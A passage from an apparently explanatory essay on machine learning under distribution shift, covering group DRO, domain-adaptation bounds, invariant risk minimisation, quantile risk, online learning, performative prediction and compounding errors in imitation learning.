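| CelebA (1,387 blond men) | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI (1,521 entailments with negation) | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

On the two image tasks, most of the gain over ERM came from treating the groups equally, which requires the group labels but not the maximisation. The maximisation made the larger difference only on MultiNLI. The results date from 2019 and 2020, but the advice about regularisation has lasted. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) repeats that low training loss on minority groups does not guarantee accuracy on new examples from those groups.

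Group DRO also assumes that each group looks the same in deployment as in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) tested this by changing what the smallest group contained. In its version of CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in the training photographs and all wore glasses in the test photographs. Worst-group accuracy under group DRO fell from 89.3% on the original data to 59.8% on the altered data.

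Their own method adds a Wasserstein ball inside each group, with a larger radius for groups that have fewer examples. It measures distance in the network's internal representation of the images instead of in pixels. It reached 90.4% on the original CelebA and 72.1% on the altered version. It therefore recovered part of the loss on the altered data, with average accuracy only about a point lower than group DRO's, but a change as ordinary as glasses still lowered its accuracy by 18 points. The gain was smaller, from 91.7% to 93.7%, on an altered Waterbirds where the waterbirds on land were ducks and similar birds in training and seabirds in testing. Each figure is an average of only three training runs.

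### A bound for when unlabelled data from Q are available

A developer who has unlabelled photographs from deployment knows something about Q and can use it to narrow the possibilities. Shai Ben-David and colleagues gave a bound for this situation in 2010. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) calls it the theoretical background for numerous methods of *domain adaptation*, which means fitting a model to a new distribution with the help of data from it. For a task with two labels and a model f from a class H, the bound is

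R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

The term ½ d(P, Q) is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate it. The last term, λ, is the *joint error* of the best single model, which is the lowest value of R_P(h) + R_Q(h) over all h in H.

To prove the bound, let h be that best single model. Wherever f is wrong, either h is wrong too or the two disagree, so R_Q(f) is at most R_Q(h) plus the rate at which f and h disagree under Q. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate under P by at most ½ d(P, Q). Under P they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most R_P(f) + R_P(h). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, with λ = R_P(h) + R_Q(h).

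Nobody can check λ without labels from Q. In the earlier case where the labels "cat" and "dog" swap places, d(P, Q) is zero because the pictures stay the same. But the swap makes every correct prediction wrong and every wrong prediction correct, so R_P(h) + R_Q(h) equals 1 for every model and λ is 1. A model with an error rate of 3.8% before the swap has an error rate of 96.2% after it. A developer who obtains labels from Q to estimate λ has little use for the bound, since the same labels give a direct estimate of R_Q(f).

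*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) adds that λ is usually intractable to compute for practical model classes. It derives a bound that replaces λ with the distance between the correct labellings under P and Q, but that distance also depends on labels from Q.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents theorems showing that covariate shift, which rules out a swap of labels, is not enough to ensure generalisation to a new distribution, even when λ is small. There may be a single model that handles both clear streets and snow, but training data without snow may not show which model it is.

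Covariate shift and a small d(P, Q) together do not guarantee a low risk under Q either. Suppose the only input is a brightness reading. The readings under P are the even numbers up to 100, all labelled "cat", and those under Q are the odd numbers, all labelled "dog". The correct label for each reading never changes, so this is covariate shift. If every model in H separates cats from dogs with a single cut-off, each model splits the two sets of readings in almost the same proportions, so d(P, Q) is close to zero. A model trained on P labels everything "cat" and is always wrong under Q. The bound guarantees a low risk when R_P(f), d(P, Q) and λ are all small, but only the first two can be measured in advance.

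Attempts to reduce d(P, Q) can increase λ. A common method trains a network to represent its inputs so that a second classifier cannot identify which distribution they came from. The network could achieve this by giving night dogs and day cats similar representations, but then no classifier using those representations could label both correctly. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* cites an experiment in which the best joint error was much higher with features from such a network than with features from an ordinary pre-trained network.

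Kim and colleagues use unlabelled deployment data to estimate the distribution of inputs, and use DRO to cover the remaining uncertainty. Their set allows the inputs to vary within a Wasserstein ball around the unlabelled data, and the relation between input and label to be any mixture of the relations estimated from several training sources. They report the largest gains over other methods when deployment data are very scarce. The guarantee still depends on the true relation being close to one of those mixtures, which unlabelled data cannot confirm.

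### Choosing the set

Critics object that the developer chooses U by hand, so the guarantee depends on how good that guess is. In his thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), Martin Arjovsky describes the difficulty, for OOD methods in general, of finding assumptions weak enough to hold in real problems but strong enough to have useful consequences.

The set of distributions can easily be too small. Model B's risk is at most 8% under any mixture of day and night, but this bound doesn't cover snow. The altered CelebA is a more worrying case, because the developers had named the right group and group DRO still lost about 30 points from the change within it.

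A set can also be too large. If U contains every possible distribution, it contains one made up entirely of a single photograph the model gets wrong, so every imperfect model has a highest risk of 100%. If the model outputs probabilities and U allows any labels at all, the safest policy is to assign equal probability to every label, whatever the picture shows. Even a modest set can make the objective useless for choosing between models. Suppose the developer adds a group of photographs taken in fog so thick that every model errs on half of them. Models A and B then both have a worst-group error of 50%.

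Small groups are also hard to measure. Only about 1,000 of 10,000 test photographs from P show night, so the guaranteed margin is 4.3 points for the night error, compared with 1.4 for the average error. When a developer compares many small groups, the one that looks worst may do so partly because of bad luck in the test sample.

Defenders can reply that ERM also relies on a chosen set, containing only P, and that this choice is often harder to justify. They can also use knowledge of how the data arose to choose a set. Hu and colleagues suggest grouping examples by the time and place of collection, since examples from the same situation are likely to become more or less common together. Sagawa and colleagues list shifts that developers have already identified, such as differences between batches in biology experiments and between groups of patients in medicine. Their additional experiments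 suggest that group DRO can keep its advantage when the groups are somewhat wrong.

The developer can also limit how far the proportions may move. For one common divergence and a small enough radius δ, Hu and colleagues show that the highest risk equals the average risk plus √δ times the standard deviation of the group risks. That gives 3.8 + 5.4√δ percent for Model A and 4.4 + 1.2√δ percent for Model B. The two models have the same highest risk when δ is about 0.02, which corresponds to a night share of 14%, as before. A developer who can say only that night will stay below half of use can set δ to match, which gives 11% for Model A and 6% for Model B.

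Preparing for the worst distribution in a set makes the developer state an assumption about the deployment that might otherwise go unstated, so others can check it. The approach works best when the developer knows which groups matter, has labels for them and expects only their proportions to change. A new hospital or a new kind of weather is not a mixture of old ones. Methods based on invariant prediction try to cover such cases by looking for relations that hold in every environment.

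## The case for relying on relations that hold in every environment

Supporters of invariant prediction expect a relation between input and label that is the same in every training environment to hold in new ones. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of a network that must tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand on green pasture and most of the camels on sand. The network can classify most of these photographs correctly from the ground alone, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference is a sign that the relation between cows and grass is unstable, whereas the shape of a cow is the same in both countries.

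A random split of the pooled photographs hides that sign, because the training and test sets contain the same mix of countries. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore keep the data from each environment separate. Two random halves of one collection would not work as environments, since both follow the same distribution.

Many supporters of this view think that stable relations are stable because they are causal. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the stronger claim that any guarantee of OOD generalisation must rest on causal structure. He defines a spurious feature as one whose relation to the label changes in some environment, so it follows almost immediately that a model using such a feature does worse in some environment, though that environment may never occur in deployment.

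### Finding the direct causes of a quantity

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the link between causes and stability into a statistical method, *invariant causal prediction*. Suppose that we want to predict a quantity Y from several measured variables, and that experimenters or circumstances may change any of those variables but do not interfere with Y itself. The process that produces Y from its direct causes stays the same. The distribution of Y, given the values of those causes, therefore stays the same too. In the linear case,

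Y = μ + γ · X + noise,

where μ is a constant and γ is non-zero only for the direct causes. The noise is independent of those causes and has the same distribution in every environment, while the inputs X may have any distribution at all.

The method uses this property to search for the causes.

1. Take a set of input variables and fit a prediction of Y from them.
2. Test whether the relation between Y and those variables, including the noise, is the same in every environment.
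3. Keep the set if the test finds no difference, and repeat for every other set.
4. Report only the variables that appear in all the sets kept.

The true set of direct causes passes the test with high probability, so any variable that appears in every passing set is probably a direct cause. The method therefore seldom identifies false causes, but it tends to miss real ones when the data are uninformative. If the environments do not differ, for example, many sets pass, including the empty one, so no variable appears in all of them and the method identifies no causes.

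Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with experiments in which biologists knocked out individual genes. The activity of YMR321C, a gene the biologists had not knocked out, varied more in the knockout data than in the ordinary data, so the empty set of predictors fails the test. The difference was no longer significant given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, so the set containing only that gene passes.

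The developer needs to know only that Y arises from its causes in the same way in every environment, not what else changed between them. This assumption excludes concept shift in the causal relation. The method also needs variables that could plausibly be causes. Pixels do not qualify, because a single pixel does not cause a photograph to show a cow. The number of sets to test grows quickly with the number of variables, and 20 variables already give about a million.

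### A river gauge

Arjovsky and colleagues give a small numerical example that shows why ordinary training favours unstable relations. To make it concrete, let X₁ be rainfall upstream, Y the level of a river downstream, and X₂ the reading of a gauge in the river:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ², and X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

Rainfall also has variance σ², which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. If we predict the level from rainfall alone, the best coefficient is 1 in both environments. If we use both inputs, the best weight on the gauge is σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, and rainfall gets the small remainder. ERM on the pooled data therefore relies almost entirely on the gauge, so its prediction would be far too high if the gauge stuck at a million.

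Minimising the highest risk over the two environments does not help. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the solution to this problem also solves ERM on some weighted mix of the environments. A model trained by ERM on any such mix gives the gauge a weight between 0.91 and 0.95.

Invariant causal prediction does not work here either. The noise in Y has a different variance in each environment, so rainfall fails the test. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a weaker requirement, under which the best prediction rule is the same in every environment but the size of the errors may differ.

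In this example, the rainfall rule is less accurate than the rule that uses both inputs while the gauge works. With σ² at 10, its average squared error is 10, about 11 times the other rule's 0.91. The case for ignoring the gauge therefore depends on how likely it is to break and whether anyone would notice.

### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) divides a model into two parts. The representation Φ turns an input into features, and the classifier w turns the features into a prediction. IRM chooses them to

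minimise over Φ and w: the sum over training environments e of R_e(w ∘ Φ),

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w.

Here R_e is the risk in environment e, and w ∘ Φ means applying Φ first and then w. Without the constraint, this is ERM. Suppose Φ keeps the colour of the ground in the cow photographs. The best classifier would treat grass as stronger evidence for "cow" in the country with 90% than in the one with 80%, so no single w is best in both, and the constraint excludes this Φ. A Φ that discards the whole picture satisfies the constraint trivially, but its risk is high, which raises the sum.

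Checking the constraint exactly means solving one optimisation problem inside another. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty, in a version they call IRMv1:

minimise over Φ: the sum over e of [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ].

In this version Φ produces the prediction, and w is a single number that multiplies it, fixed at 1. The first term is the ordinary risk. A nonzero slope means that scaling every prediction slightly up or down would reduce the risk in that environment, so w = 1 is not the best multiplier there. Squaring the slope penalises departures in either direction, and the constant λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the risk. With λ = 0 the method is ERM, and as λ grows it approaches the constraint for classifiers that only multiply.

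### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built a test for the method from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped each label with 25% probability, so shape predicts the final label 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green according to the final label, but reversed the colour for 20% of the images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

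| Accuracy of a rule based on | Training 1 | Training 2 | Training average | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |

ERM learns to predict from colour because that gives the lowest training error. The colour and shape rules conflict when exactly one of them is wrong. In the pooled training data, colour is right and shape wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 = 21% of images, and the reverse holds in 0.15 × 0.75 = 11%. Following colour in every conflict gives 85% accuracy in training and 10% in the test.

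Colour also has a lower error than shape within each training environment, so minimising the highest risk over the two environments selects colour as well. Its highest error is 20%, against 25% for shape. On held-out data from the training environments, colour's error would be ten percentage points lower than shape's.

The penalty discourages a model from relying on colour but allows it to rely on shape. Suppose labels, colours and shapes are coded as +1 or −1, the loss is half the squared difference between output and label, and the model's output is c times the colour. The slope of the loss as the output is scaled up is then c(c − 0.6) in the first training environment and c(c − 0.8) in the second. Pooled training sets c to 0.7, which gives slopes of +0.07 and −0.07, so the model is too confident in the first environment and not confident enough in the second. No c other than zero makes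 both slopes zero. If the output is instead c times the shape, the slope is c(c − 0.5) in both environments, so c = 0.5 incurs no penalty.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on the task and averaged the accuracies over ten runs.

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Empirical risk minimisation scored above 85% in training, probably because the network memorised some of the images. Invariant risk minimisation came within about 6 points of the network given images without colour.

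However, the IRM figure depends on information that a developer would not have. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by accuracy in the test environment. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with random settings and a squared loss. IRM usually had a much lower test loss than ERM, but choosing among the networks by their performance in the training environments would have selected one that did noticeably worse in the test environment than always answering zero.

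Coloured MNIST is also built so that the unstable relation, between colour and label, reverses. Colour predicts the label better than shape wherever the two agree more than 75% of the time, so shape is the right choice only if a developer expects colour to agree with the label less often than that. Arjovsky and colleagues themselves suggest that ERM is often enough when people label photographs, because annotators work from the image, mostly in the same way everywhere. They expect invariance to matter more when the label has another origin, such as a biopsy result that a model must predict from an X-ray.

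### How many environments are enough

Two training environments were enough to show that colour's relation to the label was unstable, but a photograph has many features that might vary from place to place. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a model of the data with two kinds of features. Invariant features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while environmental features have a different average in each. If the features mix linearly to form the input, the optimal solution of IRM uses only the invariant features when there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, it relies partly on environmental features and has a lower training risk than it would using the invariant features alone.

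Two environmental features and two environments show why. Suppose that the greenness and brightness of the background vary independently, each with variance 1, around these averages for cows, with the signs reversed for camels:

| | Greenness | Brightness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Country 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| New country | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Each feature has a different relation to the label in the two training countries, but their sum has the same relation in both. The sum therefore satisfies IRM's constraint and lowers the risk, so IRM uses it. In the new country, the sum's relation to the label is reversed. The sum's relation would usually differ in a third training country, but with a third environmental feature, another combination could have the same relation in all three. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect images to have far more environmental features than there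 are environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a related guarantee for linear models, which also requires many environments when the input has many dimensions. They could not extend it to nonlinear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that the penalty form can fail badly in the nonlinear case. They constructed a model that follows the invariant rule on inputs close to the training environments and the ERM rule everywhere else. With 100 environmental features, one version departs from the invariant rule on fewer than four in a million training examples, so its penalty is close to zero. In a test environment far enough from the training ones, the model follows the ERM rule on nearly every input. If the environmental features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, its error rate can exceed 97%.

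This proves that the objective permits a bad solution, but training may not find it. The networks trained on Coloured MNIST were nonlinear and mostly ignored colour. Still, a developer with data only from the training environments would struggle to tell the constructed model from a good one.

Kamath and colleagues obtained a more favourable result under different conditions. Their theorem assumes that the inputs and labels take finitely many values and that the probabilities vary analytically from one environment to another, meaning that their behaviour over a small range determines their behaviour everywhere. Almost any two environments are then enough to identify every relation that is invariant across the whole family. The theorem concerns the full form of IRM and requires exact knowledge of the training distributions.

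Samples do not provide that knowledge. Kamath and colleagues changed how often shape agreed with the label in three environments from 75% in each to 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%, small differences that sampling could produce. With λ at infinity, the only remaining solution was a model that always outputs zero. A finite λ tolerates small differences, but no one has a principled way to choose it without data from the test environment.

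### When the penalty misses an unstable relation

The penalty form can also fail on a problem almost identical to Coloured MNIST, even with unlimited data. Kamath and colleagues reduced each image to two values, its shape and its colour. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. Colour agrees with it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. The table gives the predictions when the shape indicates +1, and the squared loss in the test environment.

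| | Colour agrees with shape | Colour disagrees | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Penalty form, λ infinite | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The penalty form depends on colour more than ERM does. Its slope measures only whether multiplying all the predictions by one number would improve them. In the training environments, the third model is too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree, and these errors cancel exactly. The full constraint would require the predictions to be right in each case. Adding more training environments in which colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time does not change the outcome.

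All three models still classify every image by its shape, so their test accuracy is the same 90%. Their confidence is wrong, however, which matters if a doctor or another program uses the predicted probabilities. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images built this way, the penalty form had about the same test loss as ERM, so in practice it lost its advantage but did no worse.

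Even the full form of IRM can select the wrong invariant rule. Kamath and colleagues describe a family of environments with two inputs, each of which gives an invariant rule on its own. The first rule has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the second has a lower loss in some environments and a loss of up to 0.50 in others. If the second rule has the lower loss in all the training environments, IRM selects it, even though the first has the lower worst-case loss across the family.

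### Difficulty that more data does not remove

All these results assume that the developer can solve the optimisation problem. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct problems in which the data identify the invariant features but no fast algorithm can find them. Searching through every candidate succeeds with a moderate number of examples, but the running time grows exponentially with problem size.

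The result depends on the assumption that a certain kind of problem, finding a few predictive inputs hidden among many, has no fast solution on typical cases. Similar assumptions are common in computer science, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that this one follows from any of them. They then add to this problem a single spurious variable whose relation to the label differs between environments, so most of the difficulty comes from finding the predictive inputs, which would be just as hard without the spurious variable. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and they list structures that make the search easy, such as spurious features whose correlation with the label visibly changes between environments.

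Their statistical results are closer to what a developer can use. In a linear model with normally distributed data, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (E × γ²),

where d is the number of input dimensions, k the number of invariant ones and E the number of environments. The *diversity* γ measures how far the average values of the spurious features, given the invariant ones, differ between environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the examples needed from each, but doubling the diversity divides them by four. If the spurious features have the same relation to the label in every environment, no amount of data identifies the invariant features. The formula requires the environments to differ in every spurious direction, which takes one more environment than there are such directions. Rosenfeld and colleagues had arrived at the same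 count.

In simulations that mostly used 20 inputs, 4 of them invariant, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant inputs correctly identified from 20% to 100%. Exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method, but the number of ways to choose 4 inputs grows from 4,845 with 20 inputs to about 41 billion with 1,000.

IRM performed only slightly better than ERM on a modified version of Coloured MNIST. With 500 training examples, IRM reached a test accuracy of 72%, ERM 69% and a greyscale model 82%. With 2,000 examples, the accuracies were 91%, 90% and 93%. Shape predicts the label better in this version than in the original, so these figures are not comparable with those from 2019.

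Zhou and colleagues compared training data from the CelebA photographs, where hair colour correlates with sex, with and without a strong shared correlation. Without it, worst-group accuracy rose from 76% to 89% for ERM, from 82% to 90% for IRM and from 85% to 91% for group DRO. Changing the data improved ERM's accuracy more than switching to IRM or group DRO did, and the same was true on Waterbirds. They attribute the improvement to more diverse environments, but removing the shared correlation would also have made the task easier for any method, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

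### Average risk and quantile risk

IRM aims at every environment that could arise without a change in the causal relation, including a river gauge stuck at a million. A developer may be content with less. *Domain generalisation* is the general name for training on several environments in order to do well on unseen ones. Gilles Blanchard, Gyemin Lee and Clayton Scott gave it an early formulation in 2011, which treats the environments themselves as random draws. If M is the distribution from which environments come, the goal is to

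minimise over f: the average of R_e(f) over environments e drawn from M.

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose a target between this average and the worst case, which they consider too cautious. The developer chooses a probability α, such as 90%, and training looks for the lowest risk level t that the model stays within in at least that share of environments:

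minimise t over f and t, subject to: Pr( R_e(f) ≤ t ) ≥ α for e drawn from M.

Two hypothetical models are built for use in hospitals. Model C is wrong on 3% of cases in 95 out of 100 hospitals and on 40% in the other five. Model D is wrong on 6% of cases in every hospital.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Average over hospitals | 4.85% | 6% |
| 90% quantile | 3% | 6% |
| 99% quantile | 40% | 6% |
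| Worst hospital | 40% | 6% |

Model C is better on the average and the 90% quantile, while Model D is better on the 99% quantile. The 90% quantile would not change even if Model C were wrong on every case in the five bad hospitals, so the developer has to choose α according to how many environments they are prepared to fail in.

To train for this target, Eastwood and colleagues calculate the model's risk in each training environment, fit a smooth curve to those risks and adjust the model to lower the curve's α-quantile. The curve extends beyond the highest training risk, which allows for unseen environments where the risk is higher still. As α approaches 1, the method increasingly penalises differences in risk between environments, and Eastwood and colleagues prove that it recovers the causal rule under certain conditions.

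Both targets again assume i.i.d. sampling, but of whole environments rather than single examples. The margin of error on a held-out set therefore depends on the number of environments. Suppose a developer tests a finished model on hospitals drawn at random from M, with enough cases from each to measure its error rate there precisely. For the average risk, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of error of 43 percentage points with 10 hospitals and 14 points with 100. As with extra images of the same patients, extra cases from the same hospitals would not reduce this margin.

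Estimating quantiles also requires many environments. If we draw m hospitals at random, the probability that fewer than 95% of all hospitals have error rates at or below the highest in the sample is at most 0.95^m. This falls below 5% when m reaches 59. Covering 99% of hospitals with the same confidence requires a sample of 299. Eastwood and colleagues note that their guarantee, too, is tight only with many environments.

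IRM requires the causal relation to stay fixed and the training environments to differ in the right ways, but it does not require the environments to be random draws. The average and quantile targets allow any kind of shift, provided future environments are drawn from M as the training ones were. In practice, the hospitals in a dataset are usually those that agreed to share their records, and these may have better equipment than the rest. They may also share equipment or staff, so their error rates are not independent. If a model's failures come from one supplier's scanner, a developer may learn little more from 59 hospitals that all use that scanner than from one.

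## The case that deployment has no fixed distribution

The average and quantile targets require a fixed distribution M of future hospitals, just as ordinary testing requires a fixed Q. Critics of both frameworks think many deployments have neither. Seldin gives the example of a spam filter, where spammers change their messages to get past it. The stock market is similar, because investors exploit any regularity in prices until it disappears.

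Some of this change would happen without the model. *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (Baby, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions high-school yearbook photographs, in which fashions change slowly. In other cases the model causes the change, as in the earlier example of congestion forecasts.

An OOD test compares training data with one other distribution, so it covers change that is complete before deployment begins. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from change that continues during use, and argue that success with one kind of change is no evidence of success with another. Researchers have developed several ways to study continuing change, each of which drops a different assumption of the usual framework.

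### Regret and the Hedge algorithm

*Online learning* treats prediction as a game of T rounds and assumes no distribution. In each round the learner follows one of K *experts*, which may be models, people or simple rules. The correct answer then arrives and shows how well every expert did. The losses lie between 0 and 1 and may follow any sequence, as long as the sequence does not depend on the learner's choices. The learner's *regret* is

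regret = the learner's total loss − the total loss of the best single expert.

Always following the expert with the best record so far can go badly. With two experts, the sequence might be one in which the current leader is wrong in every round. The learner then makes T errors, while the better expert makes at most T/2. The *Hedge* algorithm avoids this by choosing at random:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
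2. Pick an expert with probability proportional to its weight, and follow it.
3. Multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × its loss), where η is a step size.
4. Return to step 2.

Group DRO uses the same kind of update with the opposite sign, since it raises the weight of a group with high losses.

The proof of Hedge's guarantee follows the sum of the weights, which starts at K. Each round multiplies the sum by the average of e^(−η × loss) over the experts, weighted by the probability of picking each one. By the inequality used in Hoeffding's proof, this average is at most e^(−η × expected loss + η²/8). After T rounds, the sum is therefore at most K × e^(−η × expected total loss + η²T/8). It is also at least as large as the best expert's own weight, which is e^(−η × that expert's total loss). Comparing the two gives

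expected regret ≤ ln K / η + ηT/8,

and the best choice of η reduces the right-hand side to √(½ T ln K). With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, this is √(5,000 × 2.303), or about 107 extra errors. Spread over all the rounds, they add about 1.1 percentage points to the error rate.

Seldin proves a bound twice as large and leaves the sharper one as an exercise. No algorithm can improve on the sharper bound by much in general. Suppose a coin flip decides every loss. Any learner then averages 5,000 errors in 10,000 rounds, while the luckiest of ten experts averages about 77 fewer. As K and T grow, this gap approaches √(½ T ln K).

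The guarantee is only relative to the best expert, which may itself be inaccurate. If the best expert is wrong in 40% of rounds, the bound allows Hedge to be wrong in 41%. Drift makes this worse. Suppose one model is always right in summer and always wrong in winter, and a second model does the reverse. Each is wrong half the time over the year, so the bound allows Hedge to be wrong half the time, although switching models twice a year would avoid every error.

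Baby and colleagues therefore compare the learner with the best classifier for each round. To do this, they have to bring back an assumption about the data, that the distribution stays the same between most consecutive rounds. They note that learning is impossible if the number of changes grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Hedge also requires every expert's loss, but some losses can't be observed. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. When the learner observes only the loss from its own choice, Seldin's bound grows by a factor of √K, from 215 extra errors to 679 in the example. Regret also compares the experts on the data that arrived, although following a different expert might have led to different data.

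### Forecasts that change the outcome

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because an authoritative forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the answer that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, and both lie within the same limits, at least one forecast will come true after publication. For example, if the average outcome is 10 plus half the published forecast, a forecast of 20 produces an average outcome of 20.

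Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this idea into machine learning. Let D(f) be the distribution that results from deploying model f. The *performative risk* of f is its risk on the distribution it produces:

PR(f) = R_D(f)(f)

A model f is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower risk on D(f), the data that f produces, so refitting it to that data returns the same model.

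Developers usually respond to a shift by refitting the model to the latest data. In the example, suppose individual outcomes have a variance of 4 around their average, the loss is squared error, and the developer collects the first data before publishing anything.

| Fitted forecast | Held-out error | Average outcome after publication | Error after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 15 | 29 |
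| 15 | 4 | 17.5 | 10.25 |
| 17.5 | 4 | 18.75 | 5.56 |
| 20 (the limit) | 4 | 20 | 4 |

Each forecast passes its own held-out test because it matches the average of the data it came from. Publishing the forecast then changes that average. A larger test set would not reveal the problem, since the held-out score correctly estimates performance on the distribution before publication.

The distance to 20 halves with each refit. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a general theorem in which each refit multiplies the distance by at most εβ/γ. Here ε measures how far the distribution moves when the model changes, β how strongly the slope of the loss depends on the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves. In the example ε is ½ and both β and γ are 2, so the factor is ½. Refitting converges whenever the factor is below 1. If the average outcome were 10 plus one and a half times the forecast, refitting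 would give forecasts of 10, 25 and 47.5, and they would keep growing.

Refitting can also fail when the response to a forecast is abrupt. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point to schools that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off, so the outcome can jump at the cut-off. In an extreme case, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is ½ or less and 0 otherwise. Refitting to the latest data then makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and no single forecast is stable.

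Farina and Perdomo solve this by picking a model at random from those a low-regret algorithm has produced. They prove that, however the population responds, this mixture falls short of stability by at most the regret divided by the number of rounds. Refitting to all the data so far, instead of only the latest, is a low-regret algorithm. In the extreme case it gives forecasts of 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching ½. But the outcome is always 0 or 1, so these forecasts are still wrong by about a half every time. Stability means only that no other fixed forecast would have done better on the same data.

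A stable model may also have a higher performative risk than an optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 75%, and heads then comes up 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 83%, although heads then comes up only 77% of the time. The optimal forecast has an average squared error of 0.183, against 0.188 for the stable one, because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable.

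Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. A video service could reduce its errors by learning what its users like or by making their tastes more predictable, and the performative risk does not distinguish between the two. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions influence the data, but shows that such predictions are often undesirable. In Perdomo and colleagues' example of a self-fulfilling forecast, a bank expects a customer to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

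The basic framework still assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same distribution, regardless of the date or what came before, so it leaves out drift that has other causes. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to distributions that depend on the whole history of deployed models.

### An error rate of 1% per step

In a sequence of decisions, each action affects the model's next input. Suppose a model learns to drive by imitating a human driver who keeps to the middle of the lane. It chooses the wrong action 1% of the time when tested on new situations from the human's drives. When it drives by itself, a wrong action may take it towards the kerb, where the human never went. It has no training data for that position, so it may make another error and move further from the middle of the lane.

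In the worst case, the model never recovers and every later action is wrong. If each wrong action costs 1, a first error at step t of T costs T − t + 1. The chance of a first error at any given step is at most ε, so the expected total is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the number of steps. The table gives the exact expected number of wrong actions when ε is 1%.

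| Steps | Recovers after each error | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37 |

Both models have a 1% error rate on situations from the human's drives, so an in-distribution test cannot distinguish them. The roads and the car are the same as in training, and only the model's choices have changed the data. Wibowo and colleagues describe a similar problem in reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards for its actions. A learned policy may choose actions that its training data hardly cover, even though the environment has not changed.

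In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects training data from the situations the learner gets into.

1. Train a model on the expert's own drives.
2. Let the model drive, and record the situations it meets.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each one.
4. Add these answers to the data, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

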